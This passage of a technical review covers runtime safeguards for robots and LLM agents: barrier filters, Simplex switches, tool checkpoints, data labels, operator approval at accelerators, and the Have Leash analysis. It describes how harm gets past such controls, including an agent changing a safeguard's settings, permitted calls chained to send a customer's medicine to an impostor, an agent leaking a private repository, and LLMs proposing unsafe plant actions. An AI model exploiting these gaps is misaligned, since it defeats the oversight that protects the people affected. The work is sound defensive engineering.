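- *u*₀ is the command that the main controller wants, and *u* is the command that the filter sends.
- *U* is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out.
- *h*(*x*) is the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside.
- *f*(*x*) is how the state changes without any command, and *g*(*x*)*u* is what the command adds.
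- ∇*h*(*x*) is how strongly the margin depends on each part of the state, so the whole product is the rate at which the margin changes.
- *α* is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and increases with it.

The inequality, called the barrier condition, lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. A system that starts inside the safe set and always satisfies the condition therefore never leaves the set.

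On a robot, the filter can sit between the motion controller and the motors, where *u* is an acceleration and the brakes limit it to −2 m/s² or more. Let *r* be the distance to the obstacle that will be left after the 0.3-second delay, assuming the robot holds its speed until then. The braking distance is *v*²/4, so the margin is *h* = *r* − *v*²/4. While *r* decreases at rate *v*, the speed changes at rate *u*, and the margin therefore changes at rate −*v* − *vu*/2. With *α*(*h*) = 2*h*, the barrier condition becomes:

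−*v* − *vu*/2 + 2*h* ≥ 0, or *u* ≤ 4*h*/*v* − 2

Suppose the dispatcher orders "proceed at 2 m/s" and the robot is already moving at that speed, so *u*₀ is zero. The table compares what the two kinds of safeguard would do at various distances.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Barrier filter | Simplex switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 1.4 m | No change | No change |
| 2.5 m | 0.9 m | Brakes at 0.2 m/s² | No change |
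| 2.0 m | 0.4 m | Brakes at 1.2 m/s² | No change |
| 1.6 m | 0 | Brakes at 2 m/s² | Brakes at 2 m/s² |

The robot can always satisfy the filter's condition, because even at the edge of the safe set the condition requires no more than full braking. In practice, a filtered robot would have slowed down before reaching the state in the last row. Engineers can adjust *α* to choose between gentle braking that starts early and hard braking that starts late.

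The filter interferes more gently than the switch and leaves the main controller partly in control, but it gives no stronger guarantee if both use the same safe set.

The command must be able to affect the margin directly. If engineers defined the margin as distance alone, the filter would have nothing to adjust, because acceleration changes the speed at once but the distance only later. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, build a new margin from the old one and its rate of change. For the robot, this can produce the rule that its speed in metres per second may not exceed *r* in metres. However, the rule works only up to 2 m/s. At 3 m/s, a robot following it would have to brake at 3 m/s², which its brakes can't do.

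### Four designs for docking a spacecraft

Engineers can combine either way of finding the safe set with either way of intervening. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tested all four combinations in simulation. A 12-kilogram spacecraft approached another from almost 10 kilometres away. Its speed limit fell as it got closer, from about 4.3 m/s at one kilometre to 0.2 m/s at contact, and it was not allowed to exceed 10 m/s along any axis. The main controller did not account for these limits and broke them when it ran without a safeguard.

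| How the design finds the safe set | How it intervenes | Relative computing time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Switch | 1.00 | Holds the spacecraft at the limit |
| Formula | Filter | 3.25 | Acts earlier and never reaches the limit |
| Simulated backup | Switch | 11.31 | Chatters between the two controllers |
| Simulated backup | Filter | 13.33 | Looks identical to the other filter |

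All four designs kept the spacecraft within its limits. Dunlap and colleagues recommend a formula wherever engineers can find one, switches where computing power is scarce, and filters for real operations if the computer can handle them. The times are averages over 100 simulations, but they are given only as ratios, so they don't show whether the slowest design would be too slow for a real spacecraft.

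The problem was also easy for a safeguard because the thrusters could keep the spacecraft within its limits from any allowed state, so the allowed set and the safe set were the same. The designs that simulated a backup looked only five seconds ahead, which was enough here. But the spacecraft needs about two minutes to stop from 10 m/s, so a safeguard to prevent collisions would need to look much further ahead.

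### A Simplex safeguard on a real robot

In the docking study, the safeguard's predictions and the simulated spacecraft used the same equations. The newest work on Simplex, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026), shows what can happen when the equations differ. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues built a safeguard for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its planned path along a sidewalk.

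The safeguard has two backup controllers, one of which drives more slowly than the other and can recover from a wider range of positions. Before the robot set out, the team calculated the positions and headings from which each controller could return to the path without breaking the limit. Doing this separately for gentle and sharp curves took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. On the road, the safeguard only has to check the coming curve and look up the result. This took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of the 50 milliseconds available for each decision.

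Having two backup controllers was meant to give the main controller more freedom, but the benefit was small. In simulation, the robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path when the safeguard intervened with both available, compared with 0.41 metres with only the slow one.

The team tested the safeguard by reversing the main controller's steering. In theory, looking one decision (0.05 seconds) ahead is enough. In 4,000 simulated runs based on the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The real robot did much worse on circular tracks:

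| Look-ahead | Interventions | Breaches of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The proof holds for its equations, but they leave out effects such as wheel slip, slow actuators and limits on acceleration. Looking further ahead compensated for these effects by triggering the backup earlier. The team found the right look-ahead by experiment, so the result for the real robot now rests on tests rather than proof. If the 70 interventions without a breach were independent, they would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%. All three breaches at 0.5 seconds occurred when the safeguard could switch between its two backup controllers, so allowing it to switch may have increased the risk.

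Jäger and colleagues then gave control to a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. It completed three runs on an urban track with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, and the safeguard intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most. These results are encouraging, but they come from only three runs.

They chose a switch partly because filters can chatter near the edge of the safe set. But Dunlap and colleagues observed chattering in a switch and smooth behaviour in both filters. Chattering therefore seems to depend more on a design's details than on whether it switches or filters.

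### Conditions for a guarantee

A lower layer can guarantee a limit against every possible command only if five conditions hold.

**A lower layer can enforce a limit only if the hazard is defined by states the layer can measure.** Limits on distance and speed qualify, as does Hobbs and colleagues' example, a rule that two aircraft in formation stay at least 30 metres apart. "The robot is behaving dangerously" does not qualify until someone defines it in terms of measurements. Engineers must also allow for measurement error, so if a scanner's distance readings can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the safeguard has to subtract 10 centimetres from each one.

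**The dynamics are bounded.** Nobody can predict exactly how a robot will brake, but engineers may know that it will slow down by at least 1 m/s² on any floor in the warehouse. They can model the variation as a disturbance *w* with a known range, and the barrier condition must then hold for every value in that range. If the real disturbance falls outside the range, as it did for the delivery robot, the guarantee no longer applies.

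**The safeguard must have final control over the actuators.** Even a perfect filter is useless if the agent can bypass it to reach the motors or change its settings. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone with a safeguard at each layer. The highest checks task assignments, the next checks waypoints, another checks guidance commands, and the lowest keeps the aircraft stable. The upper safeguards can catch a bad plan early, when it is easy to correct, but only the lowest one monitors the final commands to the control surfaces.

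A safeguard must permit only states from which a safe action exists. This requirement, called control invariance, becomes harder to meet as constraints are added. For example, if an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted airspace, a safeguard that handles the most urgent danger first may make it climb and cross the boundary. Designers can combine the constraints in one safeguard that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying both, but this costs more and takes longer to develop. The software from Ravaioli and colleagues can also run several filters in sequence, from lowest to highest priority. The last filter protects the most important constraint but may undo an earlier filter's correction.

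**The safe action comes in time.** At 2 m/s, every 0.1 seconds of delay adds 20 centimetres to the stopping distance. The longest delay matters more than the average. The delivery robot's slowest observed decision took 4.13 milliseconds, almost 150 times its average, and others could take longer. A filter also needs a backup controller in case its optimisation finds no solution.

### What the warehouse can enforce, and at what cost

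These conditions explain why some limits cost almost nothing while others slow down the whole warehouse. The calculated limit of 2.9 m/s is higher than the 2 m/s at which the robots normally travel, so enforcing it would not delay any orders. But it assumes a stationary obstacle and a dry floor. Less favourable assumptions give lower limits:

| Assumption | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle, dry floor, detected at 3 m | 2.9 m/s |
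| The same on a wet floor, where braking falls to 1 m/s² | 2.2 m/s |
| Person walking toward the robot at 1.5 m/s, dry floor | 1.7 m/s |
| Person walking toward the robot at 1.5 m/s, wet floor | 1.1 m/s |
| Stationary obstacle hidden until it is 1 m away, dry floor | 1.5 m/s |

A robot has to obey the limit for a walking person even in an empty aisle, because someone could come into range at any moment. The owners can reduce this slowdown by buying better equipment. For example, a scanner that could detect people at 5 metres would raise the limit for a walking person on a dry floor from 1.7 to about 2.7 m/s, and the robots could return to their normal speed.

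The next table sorts some constraints by whether the lower layers can enforce them.

| Constraint | Enforceable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No robot travels faster than 2 m/s | Yes | A clamp is enough |
| Only one robot enters a junction at a time | Yes | An interlock can stop the second robot early enough |
| A robot stops before it hits a fixed object in the scanner's view | Yes | The robots already travel below the limit |
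| A robot stops before it reaches a person who is walking toward it | At a cost | All robots have to slow down or have better scanners |
| A robot stops for someone who steps out from behind racking | At a cost | Robots have to slow down at every blind corner |
| No robot blocks an escape route during an alarm | At a cost, if at all | Robots have to stay out of the escape routes |
| Nobody walks into a stationary robot | No | The lower layers don't control people |
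| Every customer gets the right medicine | No | Distance and speed do not reveal what is in a box |

The last row is typical of agents that act through software tools, where the important facts are often not physical quantities.

Whether a safeguard can keep an escape route clear (H-3) can depend on which constraint the owners choose. Once a robot is standing in the route during an alarm, the safeguard may have no safe action left, and a protective stop can create this problem by halting a robot there. If the owners require robots to stay out of escape routes at all times, the safeguard only has to stop them at a marked boundary. That is a position limit it can enforce, though the robots must make longer journeys around the routes. But if the aisles are the escape routes, the robots can't avoid them and still do their work. The owners would then need some other way to clear a blocked aisle,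 such as using robots light enough for a person to push aside.

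## Which limits can be enforced on an agent that acts through software tools?

Suppose the warehouse also has an office agent, a language model that handles customers' complaints. Its lower layers are software tools that let it look up orders, change delivery addresses, issue refunds, send replacements and write emails. A robot takes time to stop, so a safeguard can calculate how long it can wait before braking, but a refund takes effect as soon as the tool accepts the call. Whether the refund does harm also depends on facts that no scanner measures, such as whether the item arrived broken. Engineers therefore have to build limits into the tools or into a checkpoint that every call must pass.

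### Limits on single calls

Permissions determine which tools and records the agent can access. If the office agent has no tool for deleting orders, it can't delete one, no matter what a customer writes to it.

Typed commands limit what an agent can express. The agent fills in fixed fields instead of writing free text or code, and ordinary software turns those fields into actions. *SAGE-HAP* (2026), a design for a solar-powered, high-altitude communications platform, gives its agent controls such as admitting or deferring classes of requests and setting their priority. The agent can't set a transmitter's power or frequency. A deterministic program, which always gives the same answer to the same input, checks every plan. This includes fallback plans, because even putting the platform on hold requires enough energy to keep essential equipment running.

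Transaction limits cap amounts, much as a clamp caps speed. A limit on each call is not enough, since an agent that may refund up to $50 at a time could still lose $50,000 in 1,000 refunds. A daily limit of $500 on total refunds caps that loss at $500 a day, however the agent behaves.

An approval step adds a person's judgement, but the person can judge only what they see. "Send a replacement to 14 Mill Lane?" looks harmless to someone who doesn't know that the address changed that morning.

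Designers can also make actions reversible, which gives people time to correct a mistake. The email tool might hold each message for ten minutes, and a replacement might remain cancellable until the evening van leaves. This helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

Each of these limits has a part that a simple rule can decide and a part that depends on meaning:

| Limit | A simple rule can decide | Someone has to judge |
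|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Whether the agent may use the refund tool | Whether this complaint justifies a refund |
| Typed commands | Whether the address exists | Whether the customer really asked for the change |
| Transaction limits | Whether today's refunds exceed $500 | Whether the money went to the right people |
| Approval steps | Whether a person approved the call | Whether they understood it |
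| Reversible actions | Whether the van has left | Whether the shipment was a mistake |

*Beyond Task Success* (2026), which proposes a framework for governing AI agents, argues that controls during operation can enforce a requirement only if the information available at the time is enough to determine whether it is met. Designers can sometimes supply more information. For example, a robot's scanner can't identify the medicine in a box, but a barcode reader at the packing station can check the box against the order. This check detects a wrong box but not an error in the order itself.

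### How permitted calls can add up to harm

A stranger writes to the office agent, claims to be a customer who has just moved, and complains that a parcel never arrived. The agent makes three calls:

1. It looks up the customer's last order, a box of blood-pressure tablets.
2. It changes the address on the account.
3. It sends a free replacement to the new address.

The stranger now has the medicine. The agent has permission for all three calls and makes each one many times a day for good reasons, so removing any permission would stop useful work. The order of the calls also matters, because if the agent had sent the replacement before changing the address, the tablets would have gone to the real customer.

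A checkpoint can detect this only if it keeps a record of earlier calls. It could then refuse to send a replacement to an address that has changed in the past seven days unless a person approves. In STPA's terms, sending the replacement is an unsafe control action in a particular context, which includes the agent's earlier actions. An analyst has to find such contexts by working backward from the losses, because there are too many sequences to list. Five tools allow 3,125 different sequences of five calls, even before counting what the agent enters in each.

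Another option is to check the agent's whole plan before it starts, when all three calls are visible together. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes a checkpoint that allows or refuses each action at the moment of execution, and argues that validating a plan beforehand cannot replace it. The real customer might report a stolen password after the plan passes the check. A careful design would therefore check the whole plan first and then each call as it happens.

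### Labels on data and tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to find such rules and labels to enforce them. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has one tool to list events, one to change an event and one to send an email.

The analyst first asks what the people affected by the agent value, and counts the violation of each value as a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Late news of a changed meeting is another, because colleagues value prompt notice. The analyst therefore requires that emails about a change not include private information without the user's authorisation, and that the agent promptly notify everyone else attending the meeting.

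Software can't verify the first requirement as worded, because whether something is private depends on what it means. Doshi and colleagues therefore turn it into a rule about the movement of data. The details of an event are private from anyone who isn't attending it, information derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. They turn the second requirement into a rule about the order of calls, under which the agent must email every attendee after each change to an event.

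In the paper's example, the user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at noon tomorrow, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The user agrees to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the agent mentions the appointment when it emails colleagues about the change. With the labels in place, the request would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent lists the events. The appointment has the label "private" because only the user is attending it. Bob may see the details of the meeting.
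2. The agent moves the meeting. The rules allow this, and now require an email to Bob.
3. The agent writes an email that gives the appointment as the reason. The email inherits the appointment's label.
4. The email tool has a label showing that it sends data to other people. The checkpoint compares the two labels and blocks the call.
5. The agent writes a new email using only the details of the meeting, and the checkpoint lets it through.

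It is difficult to decide which data an email derives from, because the model has read about both events before it writes anything, and either could have influenced any sentence. If the checkpoint treats everything the model writes from then on as private, it will block the harmless email too, and the agent won't be able to send the notice that the other rule requires. Doshi and colleagues suggest letting the model use approved templates, or hiding unrelated events from it before it writes. For example, if the model is told only that the user is busy at noon, it can't reveal why.

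The checkpoint can also ask the user, for example when a label is "unsure". Doshi and colleagues want to limit such questions because people who see too many stop paying attention. They also consider having a second language model screen the emails, but it might not recognise that an appointment's title is sensitive, and an attacker who can keep trying has to get past it only once.

Similar rules could stop an agent from reading a private code repository and publishing its contents, as one did in a GitHub case that the paper cites. But the rules depend on correct labels for each tool. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that offers only optional hints about what a tool does. Doshi and colleagues would require labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far its output can be trusted. A company can probably rely on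 labels for its own tools, but a wrong label from an outside supplier would defeat the rules.

The team has tested only a logical model of this design. They wrote it in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic, and used Alloy's analyser to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found private data reaching an outside email when the rules were absent, but found no violations once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. This is good evidence that the rules allow useful work, but the software to intercept real calls and the tests with real tools and users are still only planned.

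### A language model in control of two heaters

Language models can also control plant equipment, where physical limits apply again. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) let one directly set the power of two small laboratory heaters. A fan cooled one heater throughout, and the model had to keep the average temperature at a target using between 0 and 0.3 watts per heater. They compared the model with a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which adjusts power according to the size, duration and rate of change of the error.

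| Controller | Mean temperature error on the rig (degrees) | In simulation (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | – | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | – | 2.12 |

GPT-3.5's error was 35% larger than PID's on the rig and almost three times as large in simulation, so the results don't really support the abstract's claim that the two performed similarly.

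Delay was one reason for the difficulties on the rig. The model took 34 seconds on average to choose a command, and once took 73. The heaters kept running meanwhile, so its process model was out of date by the time it answered. This led to more rounds of correction, which added to the delay. In simulation, Vyas and Mercangöz paused the heaters while the model was working. A warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 68 metres in 34 seconds.

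The models also made physics mistakes. In one case, a model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In another, it ignored heat losses. In a third, it calculated 30 seconds of heating in a single step instead of many small ones. One set of predictions was 0.1 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after 30.

The checks were weaker than they needed to be. A few lines of code can compare a number with 0.3, but the researchers had another language model call a validation tool and report the result. One of that model's prompts gives the upper limit as 30. The check was still useful because it sent GPT-3.5 back to correct its power settings 20 times on the rig. The paper also describes a safety override that hands control to a cautious fallback or a person if the model can't produce a valid command. In the heater experiments, though, the software applied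 the best available command when the model ran out of attempts.

The models did better at planning routes from a faulty state to normal operation through diagrams of up to 25 plant states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five corrections, but a small Llama model succeeded on only 30% of the largest diagrams. Software can check a route exactly by looking up each step, whereas checking a heater command requires an accurate temperature forecast. The diagrams were randomly generated and did not come from a real plant.

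These models are several generations old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes in physics, but a model that responds slowly still can't run a fast control loop. Vyas and Mercangöz consider PID the better choice where delay matters, and suggest that industrial plants start by using language models as advisers.

### Designs that keep the model away from the controls

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes a four-layer design in which the language model has no direct control over the plant. The model works only in a monitoring layer, where it reads sensor data, diagrams and operating procedures and proposes actions. Deterministic programs decide whether to accept each proposal and carry out those they accept.

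The verification program uses the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows how vessels, valves and instruments connect. It checks that the equipment in the proposal exists, that the plant can actuate it, and that the proposal is consistent with the state the equipment takes when it fails. It also traces the pipes to find what the action would affect downstream. Each scenario has a list of forbidden actions.

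Schall tested this on five simulated scenarios, three of them based on a standard model of a chemical plant. On 43 proposals written for the test, the program found every fault it was designed to find. In 50 other runs, a language model wrote the proposals. It proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario, and the program caught every unsafe action in the categories it covers.

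The high rate of unsafe proposals is a good reason not to connect such a model directly to a plant. The perfect detection rate is less impressive, because a program that looks for forbidden actions should find them. An action that is harmful only at a certain moment, such as closing a valve ten minutes too early, might pass if no rule covers timing. The program also can't detect when the model fails to propose a necessary action, so the plant still needs its ordinary alarms and shutdown systems.

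Other researchers use the language model only while designing the system. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, have it read a machinery safety standard and extract the quantities for a condition that ordinary code can check:

*d* ≥ *vT* + 1.5*b*

Here *d* is the distance between a person and the robot, *v* is the highest speed at which they can approach each other, *T* is the delay before the system signals a stop, and *b* is the robot's braking distance. When the distance falls below the minimum, the robot stops, and the language model plays no part in this decision.

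Engineers are meant to verify the condition before use, because a condition can be precise and easy to enforce and still be wrong, as the warehouse example shows. A robot moving at 2 m/s and a person walking toward it at 1.5 m/s approach each other at 3.5 m/s. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a braking distance of 1 metre, the condition requires 2.55 metres. But the robot takes a second to brake, and the person walks another 1.5 metres in that time. The distance actually needed is 3.55 metres.

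Huang and colleagues tested timing and equipment faults, but not how accurately the language model translates safety rules. Over 10,000 cycles, the system took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average to process an image and decide, and never more than 58. Two computers do this independently so that one can take over if the other fails. The system detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds, but took two seconds to detect a sensor fault because the designers set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A warehouse robot travels 4 metres in that time, so its safety would depend on the second computer. The distance *d* comes from a neural network that detects people in camera images. If both computers use the same network, both could miss the same person.

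The system is also meant to recognise unauthorised objects and dangerous behaviour, which comes closer to judging meaning. It scored 0.68 on average for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Huang and colleagues present these functions as feasibility studies and don't claim that any part of the system is certified.

### Approving an agent's plans at particle accelerators

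Particle accelerators provide some practical experience with agents connected to real machines. *Osprey* (2025) describes a framework that lets operators give an agent requests in ordinary language. At the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in California, an operator asked how the beam's size changed as the gaps in certain magnetic devices opened and closed. The agent found the right controls among more than 10,000 channels, looked up the range of gaps over the past three days, and wrote a script to measure the beam at 30 settings in each direction.

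The agent had to produce a complete plan for a person to review before it could touch the machine. Software enforced limits on the commands it sent to the hardware. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025), which covers the same installation, explains that these commands went through EPICS, the facility's existing control software, under the same safety constraints as operators' commands.

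In *Status of Osprey* (2026), Hellert, Martino and colleagues report that they have since replaced the framework's planner with a commercial coding agent and deployed it at seven US accelerator facilities. They treat the agent as a replaceable part and keep the safety checks under the facility's control, so the checks remain in place when the model changes.

The new version first screens the agent's code for risky patterns, and an operator then approves, changes or rejects the proposed action. Software then blocks any channel that isn't on an approved list and any value outside a channel's limits. The code runs in an isolated environment with restricted access to the control system.

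The OSPREY framework's documentation, *Architecture Overview*, traces a request to raise a magnet's current by 0.5 amperes. The agent reads the present value, 1.2 amperes, and requests 1.7. Software confirms that the facility currently allows the agent to change settings, that 1.7 is between the magnet's minimum and maximum, and that the change is within the allowed step size. It then asks the operator to approve the change.

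Some options could weaken this protection. The limits check at this stage covers the tool that changes a single channel but not the tool that runs scripts, so a later layer has to enforce limits on scripts. A facility can also skip the approval step for a tool, or let the language model decide whether to ask for approval, in which case approval is no longer independent of the agent it is supposed to check.

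Limits on separate channels also leave combinations unchecked. Two magnets could each have a permitted current but together steer the beam in the wrong direction. Catching this automatically would require a model of how the beam responds to all the settings in the plan. Without one, the operator has to notice the problem.

### What the model may command, and what checks it

| Design | What the model may command | What checks it | Evidence for the check |
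|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar agent (Doshi and colleagues) | Changes to events, and emails | Rules about labels and the order of calls | Search of a logical model |
| Two heaters (Vyas and Mercangöz) | The power of each heater | Other language models, one with a validation tool | Trials on a rig and in simulation |
| Chemical plant (Schall) | Nothing directly, only proposals | Programs using the plant diagram and lists of forbidden actions | 43 written proposals and 50 model runs in simulated scenarios |
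| Robot safety system (Huang and colleagues) | Nothing during operation | Engineers review the condition, and ordinary code applies it | Timing and fault tests, but none of the translation |
| Accelerators (Hellert and colleagues) | Settings on approved channels, including through scripts | Code screening, an operator and channel limits | Successful use on real machines |

The accelerator framework has the most realistic evidence, but it mainly shows that the agent can do useful work. At Fermilab, for example, the agent found that an old explanation in a logbook didn't match the machine's current configuration. A successful measurement provides little evidence about whether the checks would have stopped a dangerous command.

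Engineers could find out by sending bad commands on purpose. They don't need a language model to do this, because a rule gives the same result whoever sends the command. A test program could send the office agent's checkpoint 3,000 harmful sequences chosen at random from a large collection. If the checkpoint stopped all of them, the engineers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 sequences from that collection. Someone would still have to think of the sequences to put in the collection, including the one with the changed address.

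## How can harm still occur when the lower layers enforce their limits?

A safeguard is also a controller. It has a process model and issues commands that can be wrong, late or unsuited to the situation. An analyst can therefore look for a safeguard's unsafe control actions in the same way as the dispatcher's. The US Air Force Research Laboratory did this for a planned flight test called Have Leash before building the system.

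### The Have Leash flight test

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* describes a test with two aircraft, a lead and a wingman. A pilot flies the lead through planned manoeuvres. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies the wingman from a distance into formation with the lead. The wingman is a specially equipped F-16 or Learjet carrying a test engineer and a safety pilot who can take control at any time.

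The network's commands pass through three layers:

1. The network proposes a pitch, roll, yaw and speed.
2. A barrier filter changes the proposal as little as possible to keep the wingman a minimum distance from the lead and inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map.
3. A control selector sends the aircraft either the filter's command or the safety pilot's.

An envelope protection monitor sits beside these layers and tracks quantities such as airspeed, roll angle and the load on the airframe. If one of them leaves its permitted range, a safety trip makes the selector transfer control to the safety pilot, who can also request the transfer. The aircraft sends its own position and the lead's to the network, the filter, the monitor and the crew.

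The analysis starts from five losses and six hazards. The hazards include coming too close to the other aircraft, leaving the permitted airspace and manoeuvring violently enough to hurt the pilot. The appendix then lists 69 unsafe control actions and 86 requirements:

| Source of the command or signal | Unsafe control actions | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 4 | 5 |
| Filter | 5 | 16 |
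| Control selector | 4 | 9 |
| Aircraft's state reports | 3 | 3 |
| Safety pilot | 5 | 5 |
| Envelope protection monitor | 6 | 6 |
| Lead aircraft | 42 | 42 |

The neural network is the reason for all the safeguards, but it accounts for only four of the 69 unsafe control actions. These counts don't measure danger, though. The lead aircraft accounts for 42, most of which come from asking what happens if each item in its report, such as its speed or remaining fuel, is wrong or missing. The filter has three times as many requirements as the network, whose main requirement is about how to train it.

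### Three scenarios in which a safeguard acts wrongly

Suppose a sensor fault gives a false position that makes the wingman appear 100 metres farther from the lead than it is. The network flies the wingman closer, and the filter allows this because the calculated distance is still large enough. The monitor doesn't trip because it checks airspeed and load, not separation.

The analysis requires the filter to compare its inputs with recent values and with what the aircraft can physically do. This check would catch a sudden jump of 100 metres, but it could miss an error that grows by one metre a second. The last protection is the safety pilot, who can see the lead through the window without relying on the sensors.

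In another scenario, the crew turns the filter off during the flight, the wingman drifts inside the minimum distance, and someone turns the filter back on. A barrier filter can keep a system inside the safe set only if the system starts there, so the filter may now have no safe command to send. The analysis therefore requires the interface to warn the crew before they turn the filter back on.

A new geofence can cause the same problem if it appears too close for the aircraft to turn away. A correct command can also become dangerous if two components use different units. If the filter sends a speed of 500 feet per second and the selector reads it as 500 knots, the aircraft's target speed will be 69% higher than intended.

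The handover to the safety pilot can also fail. The monitor may switch control to the pilot while a faulty display shows that the automatic system is still flying, so nobody is flying the aircraft. A pilot who notices a danger must also request control through the monitor, so one fault can block both the automatic trip and the pilot's request. The analysis requires the monitor to switch control to the pilot if it develops a fault.

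The pilot may have little time to react if the filter fails. One training guideline is for the network to approach at less than 10 feet per second when the aircraft are 100 to 300 feet apart. If the filter failed at 100 feet, the pilot would have ten seconds at 10 feet per second but only two at 50 feet per second. The analysis also notes that manoeuvres within the safe boundaries can put enough physical stress on the pilot to impair them, so the network could weaken the last safeguard without breaking any limit.

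These scenarios come from a plan rather than from actual flights. Several requirements specify only that the crew shall follow an appropriate contingency plan, and acceptable rates of missed and unnecessary interventions are still undecided. The unfinished appendix has no separate table for the signal that changes the filter's settings.

### Seven ways that harm gets through

The Have Leash and warehouse examples suggest seven ways in which harm can get past a safeguard:

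| What goes wrong | Example | What can reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the safeguard share a false state estimate | The same wrong position reaches the network and the filter | A different kind of sensor for the safeguard |
| Two limits conflict | The lead turns toward the geofence with the wingman in between | One safeguard that plans for both limits |
| The model of the dynamics is wrong | The floor is wet, but the safeguard assumes dry-floor braking | Cautious assumptions, checked against real stops |
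| Control switches back and forth | A robot brakes and restarts repeatedly in front of the same box | A backup that keeps control until the path is clear |
| A person takes over too late | The safety pilot is distracted when the monitor trips | A backup that can act safely until the person is ready |
| The stop itself is dangerous | A robot halts in an escape route | Stopping places chosen in advance |
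| The agent can change the safeguard's settings | The dispatcher shrinks a scanner zone | Settings that the agent cannot reach |

The limits of different safeguards can also conflict. In Have Leash, the filter may need a hard turn to avoid the lead, but that turn can trip the monitor, which would then disconnect the filter mid-manoeuvre and hand the aircraft to the pilot. The filter therefore has to stay within the monitor's limits, so it must start turning earlier.

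### When the floor is wet

Suppose the warehouse owners raise the robots' top speed to 2.9 m/s, the limit calculated earlier for a dry floor. A pipe then leaks, and the wet floor halves the braking from 2 to 1 m/s². The stopping distance becomes:

0.3 × 2.9 + 2.9² / (2 × 1) = 5.1 metres

The scanner detects obstacles only 3 metres away. Even if the safeguard responds immediately, the robot will hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s.

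Returning to the normal speed of 2 m/s might not prevent a collision. At that speed, a robot needs 2.6 metres to stop on a wet floor, which is within the scanner's range, so it could detect a box and stop in time. But the Simplex safeguard described earlier assumes a dry floor and doesn't brake until the robot is 1.7 metres from the box, so the robot hits it at about 1.3 m/s.

Engineers can have each robot compare its actual deceleration with the expected value every time it stops. If one robot slows at only 1 m/s², the motion controllers can reduce the speed limit for the whole fleet. This protects the robots that follow, but the first robot to reach the wet patch may not detect the problem until it has to stop for someone.

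### When a filter leaves the system stuck

A filter can enforce its limit and still stop the system from doing its job. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that this can happen even if the main controller would reach its goal from every starting point without the filter. With the filter, the system may repeat the same loop forever, drift ever farther away, or settle in the wrong place.

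For example, suppose a robot has to reach a packing station on the far side of a pillar, and its controller always steers straight toward the station. When the robot reaches the edge of the safe area around the pillar, the filter removes the part of the command that points at the pillar. If the station is directly behind the pillar, this removes the whole command, and the robot stands still. At some such stopping points, a small push frees the system, but at others the system returns to the same point.

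Chen and colleagues adjust the main controller and the filter together. In simulated obstacle-avoidance problems, this could remove the stopping points to which the system returns, while keeping it within its limits. But when the safe area surrounds an obstacle, designers can't remove every stopping point. At best, they can leave a single one that the system moves away from after a small disturbance. The method covers only linear systems with linear main controllers, so it can't be applied directly to a neural network.

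A stuck robot keeps its distance from people and obstacles, so it avoids H-1 and H-2. But if the robot is standing in an escape route when an alarm sounds, it causes H-3.

### Robots that each obey every limit

Some hazards exist only in the combination of several robots' positions. Suppose a corridor leading to a fire exit is 3 metres wide, and people need 1.2 metres to get through. Each robot is 0.8 metres wide, and its motion controller lets it stand in the corridor only if it leaves at least 1.2 metres free. With *n* robots side by side, the free width in metres is:

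3 − 0.8*n*

One robot in the corridor leaves 2.2 metres free, two leave 1.4, and three leave only 0.6, which blocks the exit. Each motion controller checks only its own robot against a map of the corridor, so each calculates that 2.2 metres remain free. All three robots stay within their limits, and their protective stops could make the blockage worse by holding them in place when people approach.

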